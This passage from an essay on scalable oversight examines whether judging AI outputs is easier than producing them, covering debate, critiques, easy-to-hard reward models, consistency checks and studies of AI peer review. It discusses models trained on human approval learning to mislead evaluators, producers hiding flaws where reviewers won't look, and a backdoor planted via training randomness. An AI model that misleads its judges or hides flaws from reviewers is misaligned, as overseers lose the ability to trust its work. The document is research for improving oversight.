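In the discussion under his post, Wentworth gives other examples of what a judge can lack. Someone choosing a refrigerator may not know their long-term values well enough to describe the best one. A reader can check a biology paper for statistical tricks, but the paper may not contain enough information to show whether its main result is true. And if 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails, a worker may never find out whether their part was good. Pairwise comparison helps the refrigerator buyer,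 who can choose between two refrigerators without describing the ideal one, but it doesn't supply the information missing from the biology paper or show which part of the product was faulty.

He also suspects that easy cases dominate the debate because they are the easiest to describe. The fields where outsiders can judge the work are also the ones where people readily explain it and pay others to do it.

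Estimates of the effort involved can also leave out the work of learning to judge. Cryptographers spent many years discovering the kinds of attack a cipher has to withstand. Designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken only a fraction of that effort once they knew what to look for, and they still cannot prove that it is secure.

### Checking a proof, finding a flaw and choosing between good outputs

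The slogan runs together three abilities that call for different evidence.

Checking a proof can be easier than finding one. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Leike cites this as formal support for the slogan that evaluation is easier than generation. But NP only includes problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't support the slogan for tasks with no such check. For example, nobody knows how to write a program that confirms which of two treatment plans is better.

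Wentworth offers a case where judging is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano answers that a judge doesn't have to assess arbitrary programs, because the judge can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for one that does. This works with honest producers, but it fails if someone can write a program that never stops even though it seems obvious that it will.

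Finding a flaw is harder than checking a proof written out for a computer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Someone who hides a security hole in a program needs only one good place for it, while a reviewer has to search the whole program. Christiano accepts this, but points out that a flaw is much easier to confirm once someone has shown where it is. He looked at some entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

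Wentworth doubts that such examples prove much, because people would rarely notice the flaws that are hardest to confirm. He cites jury trials, which he considers very unreliable, as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a valid objection even when a lawyer explains it. Christiano suggests looking at flaws that take one, ten or 100 hours to recognise, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. Computer security is one such field, because a researcher who can't convince anyone that a hole exists can still prove it by breaking in.

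A judge choosing between two good outputs may have no proof to check and no flaw to find. Two treatment plans, for example, could both be free of errors and still differ in how well patients do. The judge then has to weigh their differences or predict their effects. Hwang and colleagues, as well as Jha, found that agreement between experts who try this can be close to chance. Disagreement alone can't show how often the experts were wrong, because measuring that requires pairs with a known winner.

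### A gap that can be measured

Motwani and colleagues turned the slogan into a quantity before they used it to train their story-writing model. Let Q(x, y) be the quality, from 0 to 1, of response y to prompt x. A model's generative ability is the average quality of a single response:

G = E[Q(x, y)]

Now let the model write N responses to the same prompt and choose its favourite, y*. Its ability to evaluate its own work is the average quality of that choice:

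V(N) = E[Q(x, y*)]

The model has a generation–evaluation gap if V(N) − G is greater than zero for some N. (They call it the generation–verification gap.)

To test for a gap, the researchers had Qwen3-4B write several stories for each prompt and compare every pair. GPT-5.2 then compared the story that won most often with five other stories for the same prompt. The chosen story won more than half of these comparisons even when Qwen3-4B had only two candidates to choose from. The win rate rose with the number of candidates, and was higher for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family at every number tested.

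Even a poor judge can have a gap by this definition. If quality follows a normal curve, a perfect judge choosing from eight stories picks one that is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations better than a random story. A judge whose impressions have a correlation of only 0.2 with quality still gains 0.28 standard deviations, but would put only 56% of random pairs in the right order.

The test also uses stories that the model itself wrote. Picking the best of them shows that the model can recognise its own better work, which leaves open whether it could recognise something beyond its range. For superhuman outputs, the relevant candidates come from a stronger system S and the choice from a weaker judge J. The useful quantity is

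E[Q(the output J picks from N by S)] − E[Q(one output by S)]

This can be zero even if J is good at sorting its own work, because S's outputs may differ in ways that J has never had to notice.

Calculating either quantity also requires Q. Motwani and colleagues treated a stronger model's verdicts as the truth, but no comparable standard exists for outputs too good for any available judge to assess. Even for ordinary stories, GPT-5.2 and the smaller models may share tastes that readers don't. Shared taste is unlikely to explain everything, though, because people preferred the trained model's stories, as reported earlier.

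They expected the gap to grow with a model's size, and the training results were consistent with this. After training by their method, a model with 0.6 billion parameters beat its starting version 54.6% of the time, and one with 14 billion did so 75.2% of the time. In each case the judge was a copy of the starting model, so a larger model also had a more capable judge. Human judges don't become more capable when a developer trains a larger model.

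### Experts asked which research idea worked

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, provide the kind of test that the disagreement studies lack, one in which experiments had already settled the answer. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a language model's safeguards, and asked which had worked better, using descriptions that left out the results. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on more of them counted as the better one.

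The full test set contains 1,585 pairs. To see how well people do, the researchers chose 45 pairs about language models, on five topics such as reasoning and agents. They recruited 25 experts, five for each topic. About two thirds of the experts had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

| Judge | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
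| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. It had a tool that searched for related papers and summarised them. It was right on 77% of all 1,585 pairs.

With only 45 pairs, the expert majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. As calculated earlier, a judge who is right 60% of the time can drive steady progress, so the sample is too small to rule out useful expert judgement. The system's lead of seven pairs may also be partly luck, although the researchers scored it more strictly, asking it about each pair in both orders and counting it wrong if its answers conflicted.

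The best experts' score of 60.0% is less encouraging than it looks, because Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their results on the same pairs. If five people each tossed a coin to judge nine pairs, the average number per topic, the highest scorer would typically get about 69% right.

The experts' agreement is also lower than it appears. On average, an expert's verdict matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, which the paper compares with agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. If all five experts voted on every pair, the 75.1% figure means that two experts agreed, on average, on between 55% and 63% of pairs. This is slightly more often than chance, yet their verdicts were no more accurate than chance, perhaps because the same features misled several of them.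 Wen and colleagues report that people often fell for mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, while the system did not.

The system scored 77% on the full set, so the descriptions and earlier papers together usually held enough information to do much better than chance. This weakens the excuse that nobody could have predicted the results from the descriptions. The 45 pairs were harder, though, and the experts might have done better on the rest.

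This is a direct test of expert pairwise judgement because the experts compared two outputs in their own field and an experiment, rather than another opinion, determined who was right. The result also fits poorly with the slogan, because many of these researchers had produced ideas of the same kind yet could not tell which ones would work.

However, the experts in the study were predicting how ideas on paper would turn out, rather than judging finished work. Someone who reads a completed proof or watches a backflip has much more to go on. The ideas in the main test also came from humans, so the study can't show how judgement changes when the work is above human level. And winning on more benchmarks is only one measure of a good idea, since researchers can still learn something important from a method that loses.

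A smaller test used 35 unpublished ideas, some of them from an AI system, that researchers had since carried out. The fine-tuned system was right 63.6% of the time, so its success doesn't seem to depend on having seen the papers.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) followed this up with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Models predicted which idea in each pair would do better on one named benchmark, whereas the earlier study combined several. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time after training on known results, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The main test covers ideas from the same years as the training data, which makes it less like forecasting than the earlier study. These figures confirm that models can learn the task, but they cover only models,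 so they don't show whether other human experts would also do no better than chance.

Both studies found that a model trained to give only a verdict did better than one trained to explain itself first. In the follow-up, accuracy was 71.35% with explanations. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% when it learned from its own randomly chosen explanations and 77.0% when it learned from results alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that the explanations were unsound, because the model that wrote them was close to guessing. So a judge's reasons can be a poor guide to which output is better, even when the information needed to choose is available.

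### Training against the judge

The research ideas came from people who wanted their methods to work and had not been trained to appeal to the 25 experts. But training a policy on human approval rewards whatever wins approval, including mistakes that look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback makes people worse at judging its outputs. Over 150 hours of evaluation, people assessed the model's answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems from before and after this training. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct. After training, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs as right (the false positive rate) rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs.

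A re-examination has largely undermined this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found major bugs in the original code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. We therefore shouldn't use the two percentages to estimate how ordinary training affects judges. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

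The damage this incentive does depends on whether misleading a judge is easier than doing good work. Wentworth argues that it usually is, using a counting argument. Only a tiny fraction of all possible ten-page research proposals would convince a reviewer, and only a tiny fraction of those would also be correct. If, for illustration, 2^200 proposals would convince the reviewer and 2^100 of those are correct, then only one convincing proposal in 2^100, or about 10^30, is correct.

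Christiano objected that the same count applies to proposals by people, and that it gives a similarly bleak result for any reviewer who isn't nearly perfect. Neither people nor AI systems pick convincing proposals at random, so the count doesn't show whether a real search will first find a good proposal or one that only fools the reviewer. Christiano thinks fooling a reviewer is easier when the reviewer looks only briefly. With a long inspection and well-informed critics pointing out flaws, he expects good work to become the easier way to win approval, though how soon depends on the kind of work.

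Wentworth replied that human authors have an advantage the count leaves out. They can follow their own reasoning and have grounds to trust it, whereas an AI system could present convincing reasoning that had little to do with how it reached its proposal.

### When recognition goes further than production

People are best able to recognise work they could not produce when they can see its consequences. Before the experiments, experts could not tell which research idea would win, but afterwards anyone could read the winner from a table. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts fields by how people check the work. In some, the work only has to improve a number, such as a model's prediction error. In sciences like physics and biology, the questions are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics have settled many of them. In philosophy, political argument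 and speculation about the far future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith worries most about human judgement in these last fields, and places some alignment research among them.

A judge can't rely on an output's consequences when they would take too long to appear or be too harmful to allow. Leike gives the example of a program that might contain malicious code. Running the program would show what it does, but a suspicious reviewer has to read it first, and might find it easier to write a new program than to find a hidden flaw in this one.

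Judges also do better when two outputs differ in only one part. If two treatment plans differ only in when the patient takes a drug, the judge can ignore everything else. The research ideas often involved entirely different methods, so the experts had to predict how each would perform before they could compare them. But the difference has to be large enough to see. Christiano gives the example of asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A judge without precise instruments can't tell whether a pile of almost exactly six inches qualifies, but can ask for one that is clearly taller. A change to one part must also improve the whole, and the worker who made one of 100 parts had no way to check that.

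Finally, the judge needs outputs that weren't found by searching for the judge's blind spots. A reviewer will sometimes look in the right place to find an honest mistake, but a producer who wants to deceive can put a flaw where the reviewer won't look. Leike describes how someone could plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would read the training code and find nothing wrong. Carlsmith adds that people who review a colleague's work usually have some evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. With an AI system, they may have to get that evidence by studying its behaviour on tasks they can check or by examining its internal workings.

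In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment overall, but not because judging had become easier. His team had spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise hard tasks without clear answers, and had made little progress. People could still read and understand what models produced at the time. Once they no longer can, he expects improving a model to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can’t look at and don’t fully trust".

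## Helped judges, machine judges and checks against results

When people can no longer assess a model's outputs, they can do little more than guess which of two is better. Developers can instead compare the outputs by their results, give the judge help, use a model trained on easier cases as the judge, or look for contradictions, which people can spot without knowing the right answer. Each method removes one assumption about the judge but introduces a new one.

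### Letting results decide

Playing two chess programs against each other shows which is better. The rules determine who won, and the results can be put on the Elo scale without anyone having to understand the moves. A contest relies on the assumption that winning is what people want, rather than on a judge's ability to recognise good play. That assumption is true of chess by definition, but few other outputs have an agreed way to win.

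Treatment plans can't play each other, but doctors can assign patients to two plans at random and count how many recover. If the recovery rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed for each plan is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 95% level. Telling a recovery rate of 75% from one of 70% takes about 1,250 patients per plan. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts, and nobody could run a trial for each.

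*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties that a check on an AI system's claims should have. Its verdicts should be accurate, it should take far fewer resources than producing the output, and a model trained against it should be unable to earn approval for false claims. Proof checkers, program tests and the rules of games have all three. A clinical trial is accurate and hard to manipulate, but it takes far too many resources. An opinion takes few resources to obtain, but a model trained against it can learn to exploit it.

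Results can overturn reviewers' opinions. In *AI Sounds Right. That's the Problem*, Josh describes a Stanford experiment in which blind reviewers scored research ideas from an AI system higher than ideas from people. After 43 experts spent more than 100 hours each carrying out the ideas, the AI ideas no longer scored higher. Researchers can also use such results to train a model to predict later ones, as Wen and colleagues did.

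Some delayed outcomes are themselves opinions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tests AI reviews of finance papers against whether one of three leading journals published each paper within two years. Publication depends on editors and reviewers, who often disagree with one another, as the two NeurIPS committees did. An outcome can replace opinions only if it doesn't depend on a second panel's judgment, as when an experiment works or a patient recovers.

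### Helping the judge find the flaw

A helper model can read two treatment plans and write objections to each. The judge then only has to confirm a flaw, which Christiano expects to be much easier than finding one. Suppose the judge accepts a sound objection to the worse plan with probability T and a false objection to the better plan with probability F, and tosses a coin if both or neither seem convincing. The judge then picks the better plan with probability

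1/2 + (T − F)/2

A judge who notices the flaw unaided 20% of the time, and never imagines one in the better plan, is right 60% of the time. If the helper raises that 20% to 72%, accuracy rises to 86%. But if the helper also persuades the judge of a false objection to the better plan 30% of the time, accuracy is only 71%. How much critiques help therefore depends on whether the helper finds the important flaws and whether the judge can tell sound objections from false ones.

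In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before the judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). If a claim rests on ten others, and each of those on ten more, an argument ten levels deep has ten billion claims at the bottom. The opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows a single path of ten steps instead of checking them all. In an idealised model with perfect debaters, a judge of limited ability could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP. Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, rather than that the judge can follow the whole argument.

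In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured how much debate helped judges answer reading questions with two possible answers. Only the debaters could read the story. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of machine judges from 48% to 76%.

These judges could have understood the text but weren't shown it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped machine judges when only the debaters could see the text. Results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information. Someone who can read two treatment plans but doesn't understand them may therefore gain much less from debate than the 28 points in the reading test.

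### Breaking a large choice into small ones

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, object that critiques and debates come too late for long projects, because an early misunderstanding is expensive to reverse. Their system questions the user before the work begins:

1. The user makes a brief request, for example for a recipe-sharing website.
2. A model splits the project into a tree of small decisions.
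3. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know".
4. The model summarises the answers, revises the remaining questions to fit them, and finally writes a document that lists what the website must do.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system by *sandwiching*, in which someone who can't do a task directs a model that can, and the result is compared with an expert standard. The standard here was a set of requirement documents for 37 existing websites. Language models had written these documents from the sites' components and public descriptions. DeepSeek-R1 played a user who wanted the website described in each document but lacked technical knowledge. A machine judge then calculated what share of the original requirements the new document met.

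| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Small choices did best with all three models. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues emphasise is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554 with small choices. But Gemini's coding tool, which involved no questions, did better than free conversation, and small choices improved on the tool by 19%. For Claude, the improvement over the coding tool was less than 4%.

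Also, the scores measure how fully a document captured wishes the user already had, rather than whether the user could pick the better of two documents. Since the targets described existing websites, nothing in the experiment was beyond human level.

Splitting a choice into smaller ones means the judge no longer has to take in the whole, but it assumes that good parts make a good whole. Someone who gets 90% of small choices right will average nine out of ten, which may be fine for a website. But they will get all ten right only 35% of the time, which is not good enough for a proof, where one wrong step ruins the rest. The person, or the model that generates the questions, must also detect when one answer depends on another, as a dose depends on the drug.

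### Training on easy cases and judging hard ones

People can still judge easy work reliably, so developers can train a reward model on easy cases and apply it to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), using MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models to assess solution steps on problems from levels 1 to 3, then used these models to score attempts at levels 4 and 5.

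The reward models were useful both for choosing among finished solutions and for training. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when the reward model ranked 1,024 attempts at each problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning against such a reward model scored 34.0%. The test mixes easy and hard problems, so these scores don't show how well the method did on the hard ones.

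This approach doesn't require anyone to judge the hard outputs, but *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* does assume that humans supervise the easy ones well. The reward model's standard of quality must also carry over from easy outputs to hard ones. That is plausible in mathematics, where a long solution consists of steps much like those in a short one, and an answer key shows whether the transfer worked. A plan for a patient with several rare illnesses could fail in ways that no simple case does, and there would be no answer key to check it against.

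A developer could still measure how quickly the transfer weakens by training on level 1 and testing on level 2, then on level 3, and so on up to the hardest work people can check. If accuracy falls a little at each level, that gives some idea of how far to trust the reward model beyond the last level tested. This test can't reveal a kind of mistake that first appears above human level.

### Contradictions that anyone can see

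Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still tell that two contradictory answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to find mistakes where nobody could grade the answers directly. A chess engine gave opposite assessments of positions that were equivalent under the rules. An AI system that made bail decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

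Some contradictions also show the minimum size of the error. Suppose a model gives plan A an 80% chance of being better than plan B, but gives B a 60% chance of being better when the plans are shown in the opposite order. The two figures add up to 140% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is wrong by 20 points or more. A model that predicts recovery for 60% of women, 65% of men and 70% of all patients has also made a mistake, because the overall rate must lie between the rates for women and men.

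A consistency check can be run without knowing the right answer, because it tests a rule that holds whatever the right answer is. It catches only mistakes that break the rule. A judge who always picks the longer output will give the same verdict whichever output is shown first, and will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but these verdicts ignore which output is better. Training a model to pass such checks could therefore make its mistakes more consistent without making them less common.

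### A machine judge compares peer reviews

Developers often replace a human judge with another model, because a model is cheaper and doesn't get tired. Peer review of research papers is a good test of machine judges, since reviewing requires expertise and nobody has an answer key for a good review.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before the authors send them to a journal. The papers had received 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

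Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and in the other, it had a prompt written for it and could search the web. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so that no model would assess its own company's work. For each paper, GPT-5.5 first decided which topics a review should cover, then compared the AI and human reviews on those topics.

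Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall to the human one in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). If the 30 judgements were independent, the true rate would plausibly be between 70% and 95%, but they cover only ten papers, so the uncertainty is larger. King and Worthington also found that the AI reviews had no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

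Any feature that every AI review had and every human review lacked could explain the 100% win rate, even if it didn't make the reviews more useful. Thoroughness may be one such feature, because rapidPeer prompts for comprehensive reviews and the judge compared the reviews topic by topic. The political scientist Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that the best human reviews pick out the few faults that matter rather than listing them all.

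Musgrave also objects that the judges could not see the papers, so they may have preferred the AI reviews for their form rather than their scholarship. The version of 28 October partly answers this. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for a preference for machine text, and they checked each review's claims against the manuscript. Checking the claims matters more because it doesn't depend on anyone's preference, but a review could contain only true claims and still miss a paper's main weakness.

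Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a comparison on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews can earn high aggregate scores, but recommends using several measures.

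King and Worthington did not measure how much the papers improved after their authors revised them. Measuring this would replace opinions about the reviews with a result, though someone would then have to judge the revised papers.

### Scientists rate single criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (May 2026) divided reviews into single criticisms instead of comparing them whole. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, each of which could write up to five per paper. The scientists marked whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. For those with at least some significance, they also marked whether the evidence was sufficient. They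 also named the best human reviewer of each paper.

| Measure | Best human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Significance (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Sufficient evidence | 92.2% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| Correct, highly significant and well supported | 48.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. On the combined measure in the last row, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. Asking judges only which of two whole reviews was better would not have shown this trade-off.

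The scientists' overall verdicts were less favourable to AI than the ratings of single criticisms. The scientists considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models' reviews in 30% to 32%. Kim and colleagues think the verdicts agree with the ratings. The order of the three models does match, but GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human in the ratings and slightly behind in the verdicts.

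The limit of five criticisms may explain the difference. Across all ratings, the best human reviewers' criticisms met all three conditions 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's, so the human reviews gave authors about twice as much good advice, though they also contained more weak criticisms. King and Worthington's editors did not know which reviews came from AI, but the scientists evidently did, since the survey asked them about the AI reviewers by name. King and Worthington also used a newer model, so we can't attribute the gap between 87% and 48.6% to any one cause.

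Ratings on fixed criteria are still opinions. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kappa was low because the scientists marked most criticisms as correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. If both used the label "incorrect" equally often, when one scientist used it, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure that corrects less for chance in such lopsided data, and it gives 0.82. Either way, the scientists seldom agreed on which criticisms were wrong, and the models' apparent deficit in correctness is only 6 to 10 points.

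The scientists' comments show that detecting a false criticism can require reading the paper or knowing the field. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air quality had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in detail. GPT-5.2 requested publication of the settings behind a particle physics paper's analysis, but the expert explained that CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it. GPT-5.2 also read another paper's source code and found an inconsistency that every other reviewer had missed. The expert rarely checks code because it takes too long.

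### Planted errors

Researchers can also put errors into a paper and count how many a reviewer finds, which gives them an answer key that ordinary reviews lack. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes such a test led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The test reused three papers on clinical trials from a 2008 study, in which 607 human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Of 15 language models, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half. On 58 clinical studies from 2026, the success rate reached 99%.

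The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had told them to list every error, so some may have stopped at the first one serious enough to justify rejection. The models could also draw on modern guidelines for clinical research. But the gap is large, and it doesn't depend on a judge's preference for one style of review.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
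| Choosing the better of two whole reviews | Strengths that nobody listed in advance | False or trivial points in a persuasive review |
| Rating single criticisms | False, trivial and unsupported points | Problems that no reviewer raised |
| Planting errors | Known errors that a reviewer overlooks | False alarms, and faults unlike the planted ones |
| Waiting for publication | Whether a review predicts editors' decisions | Whether the editors were right |

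The methods have different blind spots, so they are more convincing together than any one alone. They support the claim that current models find many real faults, including some that experts miss. They give less support to the claim that AI reviews are better as a whole, which rests mostly on preferences.

### When machine judges agree

Using a judge from another company prevents a model from assessing its own work but doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) had 18 models from 11 developers rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance, then compared their choices with passages readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picked 14. Two readers shared 4.1 of these, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

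Much of this overlap arises because readers and models all favour sentences of a certain length or position. After correcting for that, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more. This pair was unusually close, as the median agreement across all pairs of models was 2.3 times that of two readers. Selecting the models' sentences by the same procedure as the readers' halved the gap between the leading pair and the readers.

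Choosing important sentences is a different task from judging outputs, and models might agree because they share the same skills rather than the same faults. But no model agreed with the readers detectably more than the readers agreed with each other. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in peer review, where about 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

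As with visible signs of quality, adding more machine judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.2, averaging the scores of ten judges reduces the error only as much as averaging 3.6 independent ones would, and averaging a thousand reduces it less than averaging five independent ones would. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all the models share to the same degree.

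One such preference may be for machine-written text, a risk that King and Worthington acknowledge, citing earlier research. It could favour the AI review whichever company made the judge. Their editors provide some evidence that this doesn't explain the whole result, although people can also be swayed by fluent writing. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in training, a biased judge can also pass traits on to another model through its verdicts alone, even when the outputs are unrelated to those traits.
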